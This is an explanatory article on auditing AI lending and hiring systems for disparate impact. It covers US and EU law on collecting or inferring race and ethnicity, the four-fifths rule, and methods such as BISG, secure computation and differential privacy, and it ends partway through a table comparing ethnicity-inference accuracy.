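# Auditing AI systems for disparate impact without centralizing sensitive attributes

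## What does a disparate impact audit measure, and what data does it need?

Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral produces worse outcomes for a protected group, such as women or a racial minority, regardless of intent. To check an AI system for disparate impact, an auditor takes the decisions that the system made or informed, sorts them by group and compares the results. Sorting them requires data on a sensitive attribute, such as race, ethnicity, sex, age or disability. Banks, employers and online platforms often lack this data, and there are good reasons not to let them store it with names and decisions. Researchers and companies have therefore looked for ways to compare outcomes without storing all three together.

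### Effect and intent

The disparate impact doctrine comes from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Duke Power Company required some workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither had much to do with success in the job. Lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1971, holding that the Act covers practices "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" (opinion reprinted in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*).

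Lawyers call intentional discrimination disparate treatment. A lender that marks people down because they are Black commits it even if approval rates come out equal. Disparate impact can occur even when the lender's formula ignores race. In court the two overlap more than these definitions suggest. Parents in Maryland have sued over an admissions policy for four selective middle schools, which they say the district designed to disadvantage Asian American children. The case initially failed because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. Balingit (2026) reported in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the Court agreed in October 2026 to decide whether people alleging intentional discrimination through a neutral policy must also show disproportionate harm.

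A disparity is not unlawful in itself. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel lays out the Title VII test in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Plaintiffs must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can answer that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, plaintiffs can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An audit supplies evidence mainly for the first step. In 1989 the Supreme Court declined to infer disparate impact merely because an Alaskan salmon company had mostly white staff in its noncannery jobs and mostly nonwhite staff in its cannery. Plaintiffs had to identify the practice responsible. An auditor of a hiring model therefore compares the people the model scored, rather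 than the firm's current staff.

The same lawyers concluded that liability should reach only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Nearly every qualification affects some group more than another, they argue, so liability for effects alone pushes employers to adjust decisions by race to equalize the numbers. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Duke Power ruling, and the opinion does not bind courts. Federal agencies have nonetheless moved in the same direction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau will no longer use disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The change took effect on July 21, 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*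 considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Title VII has not changed. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its disparate impact provisions, as the National Law Review noted in July 2026.

### From decisions to a disparity

A hypothetical lender's AI system has decided 2,000 loan applications, half from group A and half from group B.

| | Approved | Denied | Total | Selection rate |
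|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Group B | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, here a loan. Group A's rate is 0.50 and the most favoured group's is 0.70, a gap of 20 percentage points. The impact ratio is group A's rate divided by the most favoured group's rate, 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71.

US employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the wording in force in 2024, enforcement agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, another term for disparate impact (EEOC,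 2024). Four-fifths of 70% is 56%, so the lender would have needed to approve 560 people in group A to reach that threshold. The guidelines cover only employment, but computer scientists have applied the threshold to algorithms in general, as in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014). The guidelines may not last, since by October 2026 the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

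The 0.8 line was never a verdict. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The loan example shows why. Treat the 2,000 applicants as a sample from a longer stream of similar people. The standard error of the gap is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021,

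and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4 points either way. The gap plausibly lies between 16 and 24 points, well clear of zero. Now shrink each group to ten people, with five and seven approvals. The impact ratio is still 0.71, but the margin grows to roughly 42 points, and the data fit no gap at all, or a gap in the other direction. Sampling error of this kind affects every audit, including one with perfect information about who belongs to which group.

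*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) finds the ratio intuitively appealing but identifies many ambiguities in how agencies defined it and how people use it. The ratio can mislead when selection rates are very high or very low. If a lender approves 90% of group A and 98% of group B, the ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, yet the lender rejects group A five times as often. If it approves 1% and 2%, the ratio is 0.5, well below the threshold, although the gap is only one percentage point. An auditor can avoid most of these problems by reporting the two selection rates along with the ratio.

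Some audits compare error rates instead of approval rates. Equal opportunity, the best-known standard of this type, requires that people who merit the favourable outcome receive it at the same rate in each group. Suppose that 600 applicants in group A and 800 in group B would repay a loan, and that the lender approved 480 and 640 of them. Both rates are 80%, so the lender meets the standard even though its impact ratio is 0.71. Whether meeting the standard is enough depends partly on why fewer people in group A would repay. The standard is also hard to check, because a lender does not observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Selection rates can be compared without that information, which is one reason audits usually start with them.

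### Why deleting the attribute does not help

A model that is not given anyone's race or sex can still have a disparate impact, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Suppose the lender's model has no group data and relies heavily on where people live. It approves 80% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% from the south, with no difference between groups within either district. Of the 1,000 applicants in group A, 250 live in the north and 750 in the south, so the model approves 200 + 300 = 500. Of the 1,000 in group B, 750 live in the north and 250 in the south, so it approves 600 + 100 = 700. The approval rates are 50% and 70%, which is the full 20-point gap.

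Feldman and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They measured how well the remaining inputs predict group by the balanced error rate: the share of group A that a predictor wrongly places in B, averaged with the share of group B that it wrongly places in A. Random guessing scores 0.5. They proved that a decision rule with an impact ratio of 0.8 or lower is possible exactly when some predictor achieves a balanced error rate of at most

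1/2 − β/8,

where β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. With β at 0.5, the threshold is 0.4375. In the loan example, even the lender's decisions pass it. Guess that everyone with an approval belongs to group B and everyone with a denial to group A, and the guess is wrong for 50% of group A and 30% of group B, an average of 0.40. Guessing from the district does better still, with an error of 25% in each group.

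The theorem shows that a model could produce a disparity if its inputs are correlated with the sensitive attribute, but finding out whether a particular model does so requires measurement. A firm that deletes the attribute everywhere therefore loses the means to detect any disparity without removing it.

### Identity, outcome and group

To fill in the table above, an auditor has to join three pieces of data about each person: their identity, the system's decision, and their group. The audited firm (the organisation whose AI system is under test) has the first two, but the third is usually held elsewhere or not recorded. For example, LinkedIn has self-reported data on race and ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). Those members chose to answer, so they may not resemble the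 rest. The auditor needs each person's identity mainly to match records, using a name or account number to link a decision in one file to a group in another.

Centralizing means that one party holds all three in readable, linked form, as in a spreadsheet with a name, a loan decision and a race on every row. An auditor can calculate the disparity from just four counts, which in the loan example are 500, 500, 700 and 300. *Measuring Fairness under Unawareness via Quantification*, by Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, builds on this. Instead of comparing outcome rates between groups, it compares the group make-up of each outcome. In the loan example, group A accounts for 42% of approvals and 63% of denials. An auditor can estimate such totals without knowing much about any single applicant. In the paper's experiments, two methods estimated the disparity precisely even though they classified individuals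 poorly.

Holding the full spreadsheet is risky because an intruder who copies it learns every applicant's race along with the decision. Osoba and colleagues note that outsiders can sometimes re-identify people from results that look aggregate. They also warn of "function creep", in which someone uses a fairness dataset for discriminatory or other unintended purposes, and of members losing trust in a company that collects such data at all. In their view, these harms fall hardest on the people the measurement should protect, and they grow with the amount of data and how long a firm keeps it.

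Firms face legal risk whether or not they measure disparities. A recorded disparity is evidence for a disparate impact claim, and a firm that responds to it badly may instead face a claim of intentional discrimination. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates outperformed others. The Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. But under guidelines that the EEOC proposes to rescind, employers must keep records of impact by race and sex and protect them from improper use. If an employer has no such data and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

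The opposing danger is that unmeasured harm goes uncorrected. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns that AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. Burrows regards existing civil rights law as one of the few tools available against this, but a disparate impact claim under that law needs a comparison between groups.

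In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports on workforce demographics that it has required from larger employers since 1966. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*, quote its chair, Andrea Lucas, saying that the requirement "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination". Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for uncovering discrimination. Privacy methods such as encryption can't resolve Lucas's objection, because they only address who holds the data and she objects to what employers may do once they know the numbers.

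### Four ways to avoid centralizing

Fabris and colleagues cite a survey in which most industry practitioners said that tools for auditing fairness without demographic data on individuals would be very useful.

With proxy inference, the auditor estimates a person's group from other data, such as name and address, so nobody has to collect the person's true group. Whoever runs the estimate still sees the person's identity and estimated group, and often the outcome too.

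Secure multi-party computation is a set of cryptographic methods that let the audited firm and a separate holder of the attributes calculate the disparity together without revealing their records to each other. It hides each person's group from the firm and their outcome from the attribute holder. A private matching step can also prevent each party from learning the identities of people who appear only on the other's list.

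With differential privacy, a publisher who already has all three things adds calibrated randomness to the statistics before releasing them. This hides each person's group and outcome from readers, but not from the publisher.

A trusted third party, an organisation separate from the audited firm, can hold or process the sensitive attributes on the firm's behalf. The firm does not see which group each person belongs to, but the third party may see names, groups and outcomes unless the firm withholds the outcomes or replaces the names with codes.

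Companies tend to combine these methods. LinkedIn infers race and ethnicity from names and locations, adds randomness to its self-identification data, and runs the comparison under encryption, so that neither party sees a member's identity, group and model data together. Osoba and colleagues note that Airbnb and Meta both brought in outside organisations for their measurements, whereas LinkedIn's two parties are teams within the same company. LinkedIn therefore doesn't have to send members' data to anyone else, but the separation between the teams depends partly on LinkedIn enforcing its own rules.

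## When may an auditor collect or infer a sensitive attribute?

The law limits which methods an auditor can use, regardless of their accuracy. In the United States, a lender must ask applicants their race for a home loan but may not ask for a car loan. In the European Union, a firm needs a specific legal ground to record someone's ethnicity, and probably needs the same ground to infer it.

### What American lenders may ask

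Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), bars lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. This makes deliberate discrimination harder, but it also leaves lenders unable to use their own records to compare approval rates across these groups for car loans, credit cards or personal loans. The rule covers only questions, so it does not stop a lender from inferring race from the name and address on an application. This helps explain why proxy inference became common in American credit.

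The regulation makes an exception for self-tests. A lender may ask about race or sex if it does so specifically to check its own compliance with ECOA. It must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that it may not hold an answer or a refusal against them. Sample wording in the 2014 edition of the regulations (GovInfo, 2014) includes an optional statement that the lender will fill in a missing answer "by visual observation or surname".

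In return, the lender gets a legal privilege that bars agencies and applicants from using the results against it, provided that it corrects any likely violation the test uncovers. The privilege covers only information that the lender could not have derived from its existing loan files, so race estimates based on names and addresses in those files probably do not qualify. Asking applicants therefore gives the lender better data and some legal protection, while inferring race spares applicants the question but may produce evidence for a plaintiff.

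For mortgages, by contrast, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 and its regulations require lenders above a size threshold to ask applicants about ethnicity, race and sex and report the answers along with the lending decision. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they applied in person, the loan officer must then record the information based on their appearance or surname. Some of the collected data is therefore inferred, but lenders flag those entries, so an auditor can analyse them separately.

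Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to ask whether a business applying for a small-business loan is women-owned or minority-owned, and lets the applicant refuse to answer. The statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces also requires lenders to keep the responses separate from the application.

Lenders do not have to comply with the rule until January 1, 2028, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Small business lending rulemaking*, and the National Law Review gives June 1, 2029 as the deadline for the first reports. The CFPB issued the rule in 2023, postponed it several times and revised it on May 1, 2026. The revision took effect on June 30, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

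The rule is also much narrower than it was. The CFPB's *Unofficial Redline of the Small Business Lending Reconsideration Final Rule* (2026) shows that it now covers lenders with at least 1,000 small-business loans in each of the two preceding years, up from 100. A business counts as small if its annual revenue is $1 million or less, down from $5 million. Lenders no longer have to report interest rates, fees or the reasons for a denial. An auditor will be able to use these reports to compare approval rates by the owners' race and sex, but not the prices that approved borrowers paid. Lenders below the threshold may collect the data voluntarily if they follow the same safeguards.

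The most unusual safeguard is a firewall inside the lender. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.108 Firewall*, employees who help decide an application may not see that applicant's answers about race, ethnicity, sex or ownership. A wide exception lets the lender give an underwriter or loan officer access if it determines that they may need the information for their job, as long as it notifies the applicant.

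The firewall also applies only to decisions on individual applications. The CFPB lists "designing or programming computer or other systems" among the activities that fall outside it, so an engineer who builds the lender's credit model may see applicants' answers and use them to test the model for disparities. But where software makes most decisions, the firewall restricts the underwriter, who may have little influence, and not the engineer. The general ban on discrimination, rather than the firewall, then keeps the answers out of the model. The lender as a whole still holds applicants' names, their groups and the decisions on their applications.

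### Who still has a reason to audit?

Few American laws require companies to audit, though New York City's law on automated hiring tools does. Most firms that audit have done so because disparate impact liability made it prudent. A lender that finds a disparity early can look for a less harmful model before a regulator or plaintiff does. Federal agencies have weakened that incentive since April 2025, when Executive Order 14281 made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible".

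An executive order can direct agencies but cannot repeal a statute. The CFPB followed the order with a rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as proposed. Since July 21, Regulation B has stated that ECOA does not provide for an "effects test", the bureau's term for disparate impact. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only when someone designs or applies them as proxies for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

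The bar on asking about sensitive attributes is still in place. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, notes that the provisions on requesting information and keeping records are unchanged. However, the self-test exception, which lets a lender ask about race to check its compliance with ECOA, may have become less useful. If ECOA reaches only intentional discrimination, a lender that asks solely to find unintended disparities has a weaker claim to the exception. The lender could reply that unequal outcomes are often the first sign of intentional discrimination.

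Some lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using proxies to infer the demographic make-up of their applicant pools, because other laws still expose them to disparate impact claims. The new wording on proxies concerns the criteria a lender uses to treat applicants differently, and an estimate used only to check past lending decisions is not such a criterion.

It is too early to say how much auditing will decline. One anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks would barely change their compliance programmes, given the remaining risk from states and private plaintiffs. But two consultancies that test lending models, BLDS and SolasAI, allege in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that they have already lost work as lenders restructure. Both are plaintiffs and need to show harm to sue, so their account isn't neutral,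 but they are well placed to notice a fall in demand.

### The dispute over what ECOA covers

The CFPB argues that ECOA's wording does not cover disparate impact. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that antidiscrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits their purpose. Title VII refers to consequences with the phrase "otherwise adversely affect", and the Fair Housing Act does so with "otherwise make unavailable". ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, which the CFPB reads as containing no reference to effects. The bureau argues that the old effects test relied only on legislative history. Supporters of the rule added that the committee reports in that history date from 1976, two years after Congress wrote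 the operative words. Like the Justice Department's lawyers, the bureau also fears that liability for effects pushes firms to take race into account.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and its fellow plaintiffs answer that the phrase "on the basis of" covers discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court used the phrase in the Duke Power case to describe the barriers that Title VII removes, and the Senate committee cited that case as a guide when Congress expanded ECOA. In 1995 and 1997, Congress also declined to pass bills that would have limited liability to intentional discrimination. The CFPB replies that the Duke Power opinion used "on the basis of" and "because of" without apparent distinction, so the choice of phrase is weak evidence.

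*Inclusive Communities* is also a problem for the bureau. One section of the Fair Housing Act bars discrimination in home lending "because of" race and, like ECOA, contains no effects language. The Court still held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB responds that the Court barely explained this part of the ruling and relied on an older case about a statute with explicit effects language in the adjoining clause. ECOA has no such clause. That difference is real, but the plaintiffs only need to extend a holding on very similar words, which the bureau has to explain away.

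According to comments that the CFPB summarizes, only the Ninth Circuit has squarely held that ECOA allows disparate impact claims, while the Sixth and D.C. Circuits have assumed that it does. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Its conservative majority may well side with the CFPB, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor.

The alliance filed its suit in Washington, D.C. on May 27, 2026. It did not seek a preliminary injunction, so the new rule applies while the case continues. Written arguments run until January 12, 2027, which makes a ruling before then unlikely. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second challenge in Massachusetts on October 29. Even if a court strikes the rule down, ECOA protects lenders that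 relied on an official CFPB rule in good faith.

The table separates what agencies have done from the law that remains.

| Area | Federal agency action | Law that can still support a disparate impact claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | The CFPB removed the effects test. The housing department (HUD) proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation. | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015, and state law |
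| Car loans, credit cards, personal loans | The CFPB removed the effects test. | Some state laws, and ECOA if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| Employment | The EEOC has moved to rescind its guidelines. | Title VII and some state laws |

A lender that uses one scoring model for both mortgages and car loans therefore faces different legal risks for the same disparity. The Fair Housing Act also covers home equity and home improvement loans. For other consumer credit, the risk depends largely on state law. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful, and Maryland added discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

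On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) describes the guidance as a response to the federal retreat. It does not create new law, but it means that a national lender cannot base its compliance plans on the CFPB alone.

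### The European Union's rule on sensitive data

European law regulates personal data no matter how a firm obtains it. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits firms from processing "special categories" of personal data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer can therefore compare selection rates for men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to compare them by ethnicity or, in most cases, disability.

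Explicit consent is one exception, but it works poorly for employers. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considers this unlikely at work because employees can rarely refuse an employer without fear of the consequences. It applies the same reasoning to future employees. The board allows for cases in which refusal has no adverse consequences. A voluntary question whose answers recruiters never see might qualify, but the employer would have to convince both applicants and regulators that refusing is harmless. People can also withdraw consent at any time, which removes them from any later audit.

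Another exception covers processing that a law authorizes for reasons of substantial public interest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added such a law, Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, with effect from July 27, 2026. The AI Act already let providers, the companies that develop AI systems, process sensitive data to correct bias in high-risk systems. Article 4a extends this to deployers, the organizations that use the systems, and to AI systems and models outside the high-risk class. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the provider or deployer must meet six conditions in addition to the GDPR's requirements.

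| Condition in Article 4a | Consequence for an audit |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. | The firm has to consider less intrusive data first. |
| (b) Technical limits restrict re-use, and the firm applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation. | Codes should replace names where possible. |
| (c) The firm controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality have it. | A spreadsheet on a shared drive will not do. |
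| (d) No other party receives or accesses the data. | Sending the attributes to an outside auditor is risky. |
| (e) The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. | The firm cannot build a permanent file of ethnicities. |
| (f) Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not suffice. | The firm needs to write its reasons down. |

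Article 4a permits this processing, such as collecting ethnicity data for an audit, but generally does not require it. It expressly creates no obligation to look for bias for deployers or for systems outside the high-risk class. Providers of high-risk systems do have such a duty, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

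### Does Article 4a cover a system already in use?

A deployer, such as a bank or employer, probably may collect or infer a sensitive attribute to look for bias. The text permits it to look for bias "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes a system already in use. When a bank uses a model to approve loans, for example, only approved applicants generate the repayment records used to train the next model.

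The provider of a high-risk system has a narrower permission, tied to the AI Act's data governance rules, which concern the data used to train, validate and test a system. The broader permission covers providers only for systems that are not high-risk. A provider could reasonably argue that live decisions are test data for its next version, but a deployer doesn't need to make that argument. It is safer for the employer or bank to run the monitoring and send the provider only aggregate results.

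Deletion complicates monitoring too. A firm that checks its system every quarter needs either fresh data for each check or a retention period long enough to cover several checks. The firm would have to justify that period as strictly necessary.

Condition (d) creates the greatest difficulty for audits that avoid centralizing data. Read literally, it prevents a firm from giving ethnicity data to a trusted third party. The GDPR distinguishes third parties from processors, which handle data only on a firm's instructions, but Article 4a refers to "other parties" without mentioning processors, so it is unclear whether an auditor working under contract counts as one of these parties. Article 4a authorises providers and deployers, so a separate organisation that already holds the attributes but is neither would need its own exception under Article 9.

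Secure multi-party computation fits the condition better, because no party sees another's records. A regulator could still object that the parties exchange pieces of sensitive data, even if each piece looks random. Firms could respond by citing a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board. The court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. The case did not involve this kind of encryption, so firms would be extending the ruling to cover it.

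### Is a guess about someone's ethnicity sensitive data?

Inferring a sensitive attribute avoids Regulation B's bar because the lender does not ask the applicant for it, but Article 9 probably still applies. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that Article 9 covered officials' declarations of interests, which a Lithuanian law put online, because readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation from the name of a spouse or partner. In 2024 it likewise held that online orders for pharmacy medicines were health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else.

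Both rulings suggest that an inferred ethnicity is special category data when a firm attaches it to an identifiable applicant. The pharmacy ruling weakens the objection that a 40% probability of belonging to a group reveals little about anyone, since the court accepted information that was only probably about the customer. The auditor's purpose weakens it further, because scoring surnames to sort people by ethnicity turns a list of surnames into a list of ethnicities. A European auditor who wants to infer ethnicity will therefore probably need Article 4a or another exception.

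Colorado, by contrast, has proposed making inference compulsory. A 2021 state law prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other characteristics. In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance circulated a draft testing rule for life insurers. The rule was still a draft in October 2025, when the division extended its separate governance and risk management rules for life insurers to cover car and health insurers.

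Under the draft, insurers would estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, which combines statistics on first names, surnames and neighbourhoods into a probability for each group. They would then compare approval rates and premiums for Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates would trigger further tests to identify which external data contributed to it.

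This threshold can be much stricter than the four-fifths rule. If an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.93, which passes the four-fifths rule. Colorado's draft would still require further testing if the six-point gap is statistically significant. A single prescribed method would also make insurers' results easier to compare and stop each insurer from picking the estimator that makes its results look best. But if the method has a weakness, such as systematically misclassifying Black applicants in largely white neighbourhoods, every insurer's test will tend to share it.

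## How is a person's likely race or sex inferred from a name and address?

Colorado's draft rule prescribes an extension of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard American method for estimating race and ethnicity when self-reported data is unavailable. BISG uses a person's surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each of about six racial and ethnic groups. Health researchers developed it to study disparities in care, and lenders, political scientists and technology companies later adopted it.

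### How BISG combines a surname and a place

Let r stand for a group, s for a surname and g for a place. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone with surname s in place g belongs to group r is

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r, s).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". An auditor calculates the right-hand side for every group, then divides each result by their sum so that the probabilities add up to one. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(g | r, s) is the share of the group's members with that surname who live in that place, and no public table gives it for the whole country. BISG therefore assumes that surname and place are independent within a group. Black people named Jackson, for example, would live in the same places as Black people in general. The surname then drops out of the last term:

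P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r).

Both remaining terms come from the US census, one from its surname table and the other from its neighbourhood counts. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) describes the latest surname table, which the Census Bureau released in April 2026. The table gives the racial make-up of 156,620 surnames that each occurred at least 100 times in the 2020 census, and it covers about 90% of the population.

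The example below uses a hypothetical loan applicant. The surname and neighbourhood figures are invented, but the national shares come from the 2020 census. A group's neighbourhood share divided by its national share can replace P(g | r), because the two are proportional.

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Share of neighbourhood | Share of US | Neighbourhood ÷ US | Surname share × ratio | BISG probability |
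|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 30% | 57.8% | 0.52 | 0.260 | 12.1% |
| Black | 40% | 55% | 12.1% | 4.55 | 1.818 | 84.6% |
| Hispanic | 3% | 8% | 18.7% | 0.43 | 0.013 | 0.6% |
| Asian | 1% | 2% | 5.9% | 0.34 | 0.003 | 0.2% |
| Other | 6% | 5% | 5.5% | 0.91 | 0.055 | 2.5% |

Based on the surname alone, the applicant is slightly more likely to be White. But the Black share of this neighbourhood's population is 4.5 times the national share, so BISG gives the applicant an 85% chance of being Black. If the applicant moved to a neighbourhood that is 85% White, 4% Black, 5% Hispanic, 3% Asian and 3% other, the same formula would give an 80.5% chance of being White and a 14.5% chance of being Black.

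### When surname and place are not independent

Greengard and Gelman (2024), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, point out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. BISG estimates where Asian Americans named Kim live from where Asian Americans as a whole live. It therefore underestimates how many of them live in Fort Lee, and so how likely a Kim there is to be Asian.

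To measure the effect of BISG's independence assumption, the researchers built the method's tables from Florida's 2020 voter roll, which records race, and tested it on the same voters, so any error had to come from that assumption. BISG undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. It undercounted Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties. Yet its statewide total for Hispanic voters was 1.9% too high, because overcounts in the remaining counties outweighed the undercounts. A national lender could therefore get fairly accurate totals from BISG even when its estimates for a local bank are misleading.

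In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) consider the violation small because they found that county differences explain at most 0.61% of the variation in the character of surnames within a group, beyond what chance would produce. The two findings are compatible, since a weak dependence can still cause a large percentage error in a county with few Hispanic or Asian residents.

### What the variants repair

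The extension in Colorado's draft rule, known as BIFSG, multiplies in one more term, P(f | r), the share of a group's members who have first name f. This helps most with Black Americans, who share many surnames with White Americans. *STRATA* (Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor, 2025) cites a test on 279,000 mortgage applications in which first names raised the correlation between estimated and actual race from 0.71 to 0.75 for Black applicants, and from 0.82 to 0.84 on average across groups. Many analysts have used surnames alone because the Census Bureau published no table of race by first name until April 2026. BIFSG also assumes that first names and surnames are independent within a group, which is doubtful for Asian Americans, whose ethnic groups often have distinctive combinations of the two.

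Other variants deal with errors in the census, which often undercounts minority groups (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024, *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*). Counts of zero cause the worst errors. If the census found no Asian residents on a block, BISG gives everyone there a zero probability of being Asian, whatever their surname. Fully Bayesian BISG treats the census counts as uncertain estimates, so a missed household no longer rules out a whole group. Its developers also added names from the voter files of six southern states.

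Greengard and Gelman's calibrated version relaxes the independence assumption. It repeatedly rescales the BISG estimates until they match both the known number of voters with each surname in each county and the racial make-up of the state's voters according to a census survey. This cut the average error from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina. A lender does not know the racial make-up of its applicants, so it would have to use estimates fitted to voters and assume that its applicants resemble those voters.

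Dasanaike and Imai address surnames missing from the census table, for which BISG usually relies on the neighbourhood's racial make-up. They instead represent each name as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similarly formed names close together, and train a neural network to predict race from it. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, the average error in a neighbourhood's estimated Hispanic share fell from 12.2 to 9.6 percentage points, and to 3.0 points when the network was trained on full names from the voter files of four other states.

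STRATA replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that reads the full name letter by letter, along with 13 census figures on the race, income and population of the neighbourhood. A second model then corrects the network's output. Chalavadi and colleagues trained STRATA on about 19 million records, mostly from voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina.

### How accurate are the estimates for each group?

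Most US states, including California, do not record race when people register to vote, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026). Researchers therefore test these methods mainly in a few southern states that do. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared BISG with six language models on 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with equal numbers from four groups. Chalavadi and colleagues tested STRATA on 981,288 voters excluded from its training data.

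The table gives recall, the share of a group's actual members whom the method assigns to that group. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of the six.

| Method | Test voters | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG (surname and county) | Florida, 10,000 | 86.8% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 48.5% |
| BISG (surname and county) | North Carolina, 10,000 | 85.0% | 53.1% | 77.0% | 60.5% |
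| Gemini 3 Flash (full name and county) | Florida, 10,000 | 88.4% | 81.7% | 92.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (full name and county) | North Carolina, 10,000 | 84.4% | 80.0% | 84.9% | 84.5% |
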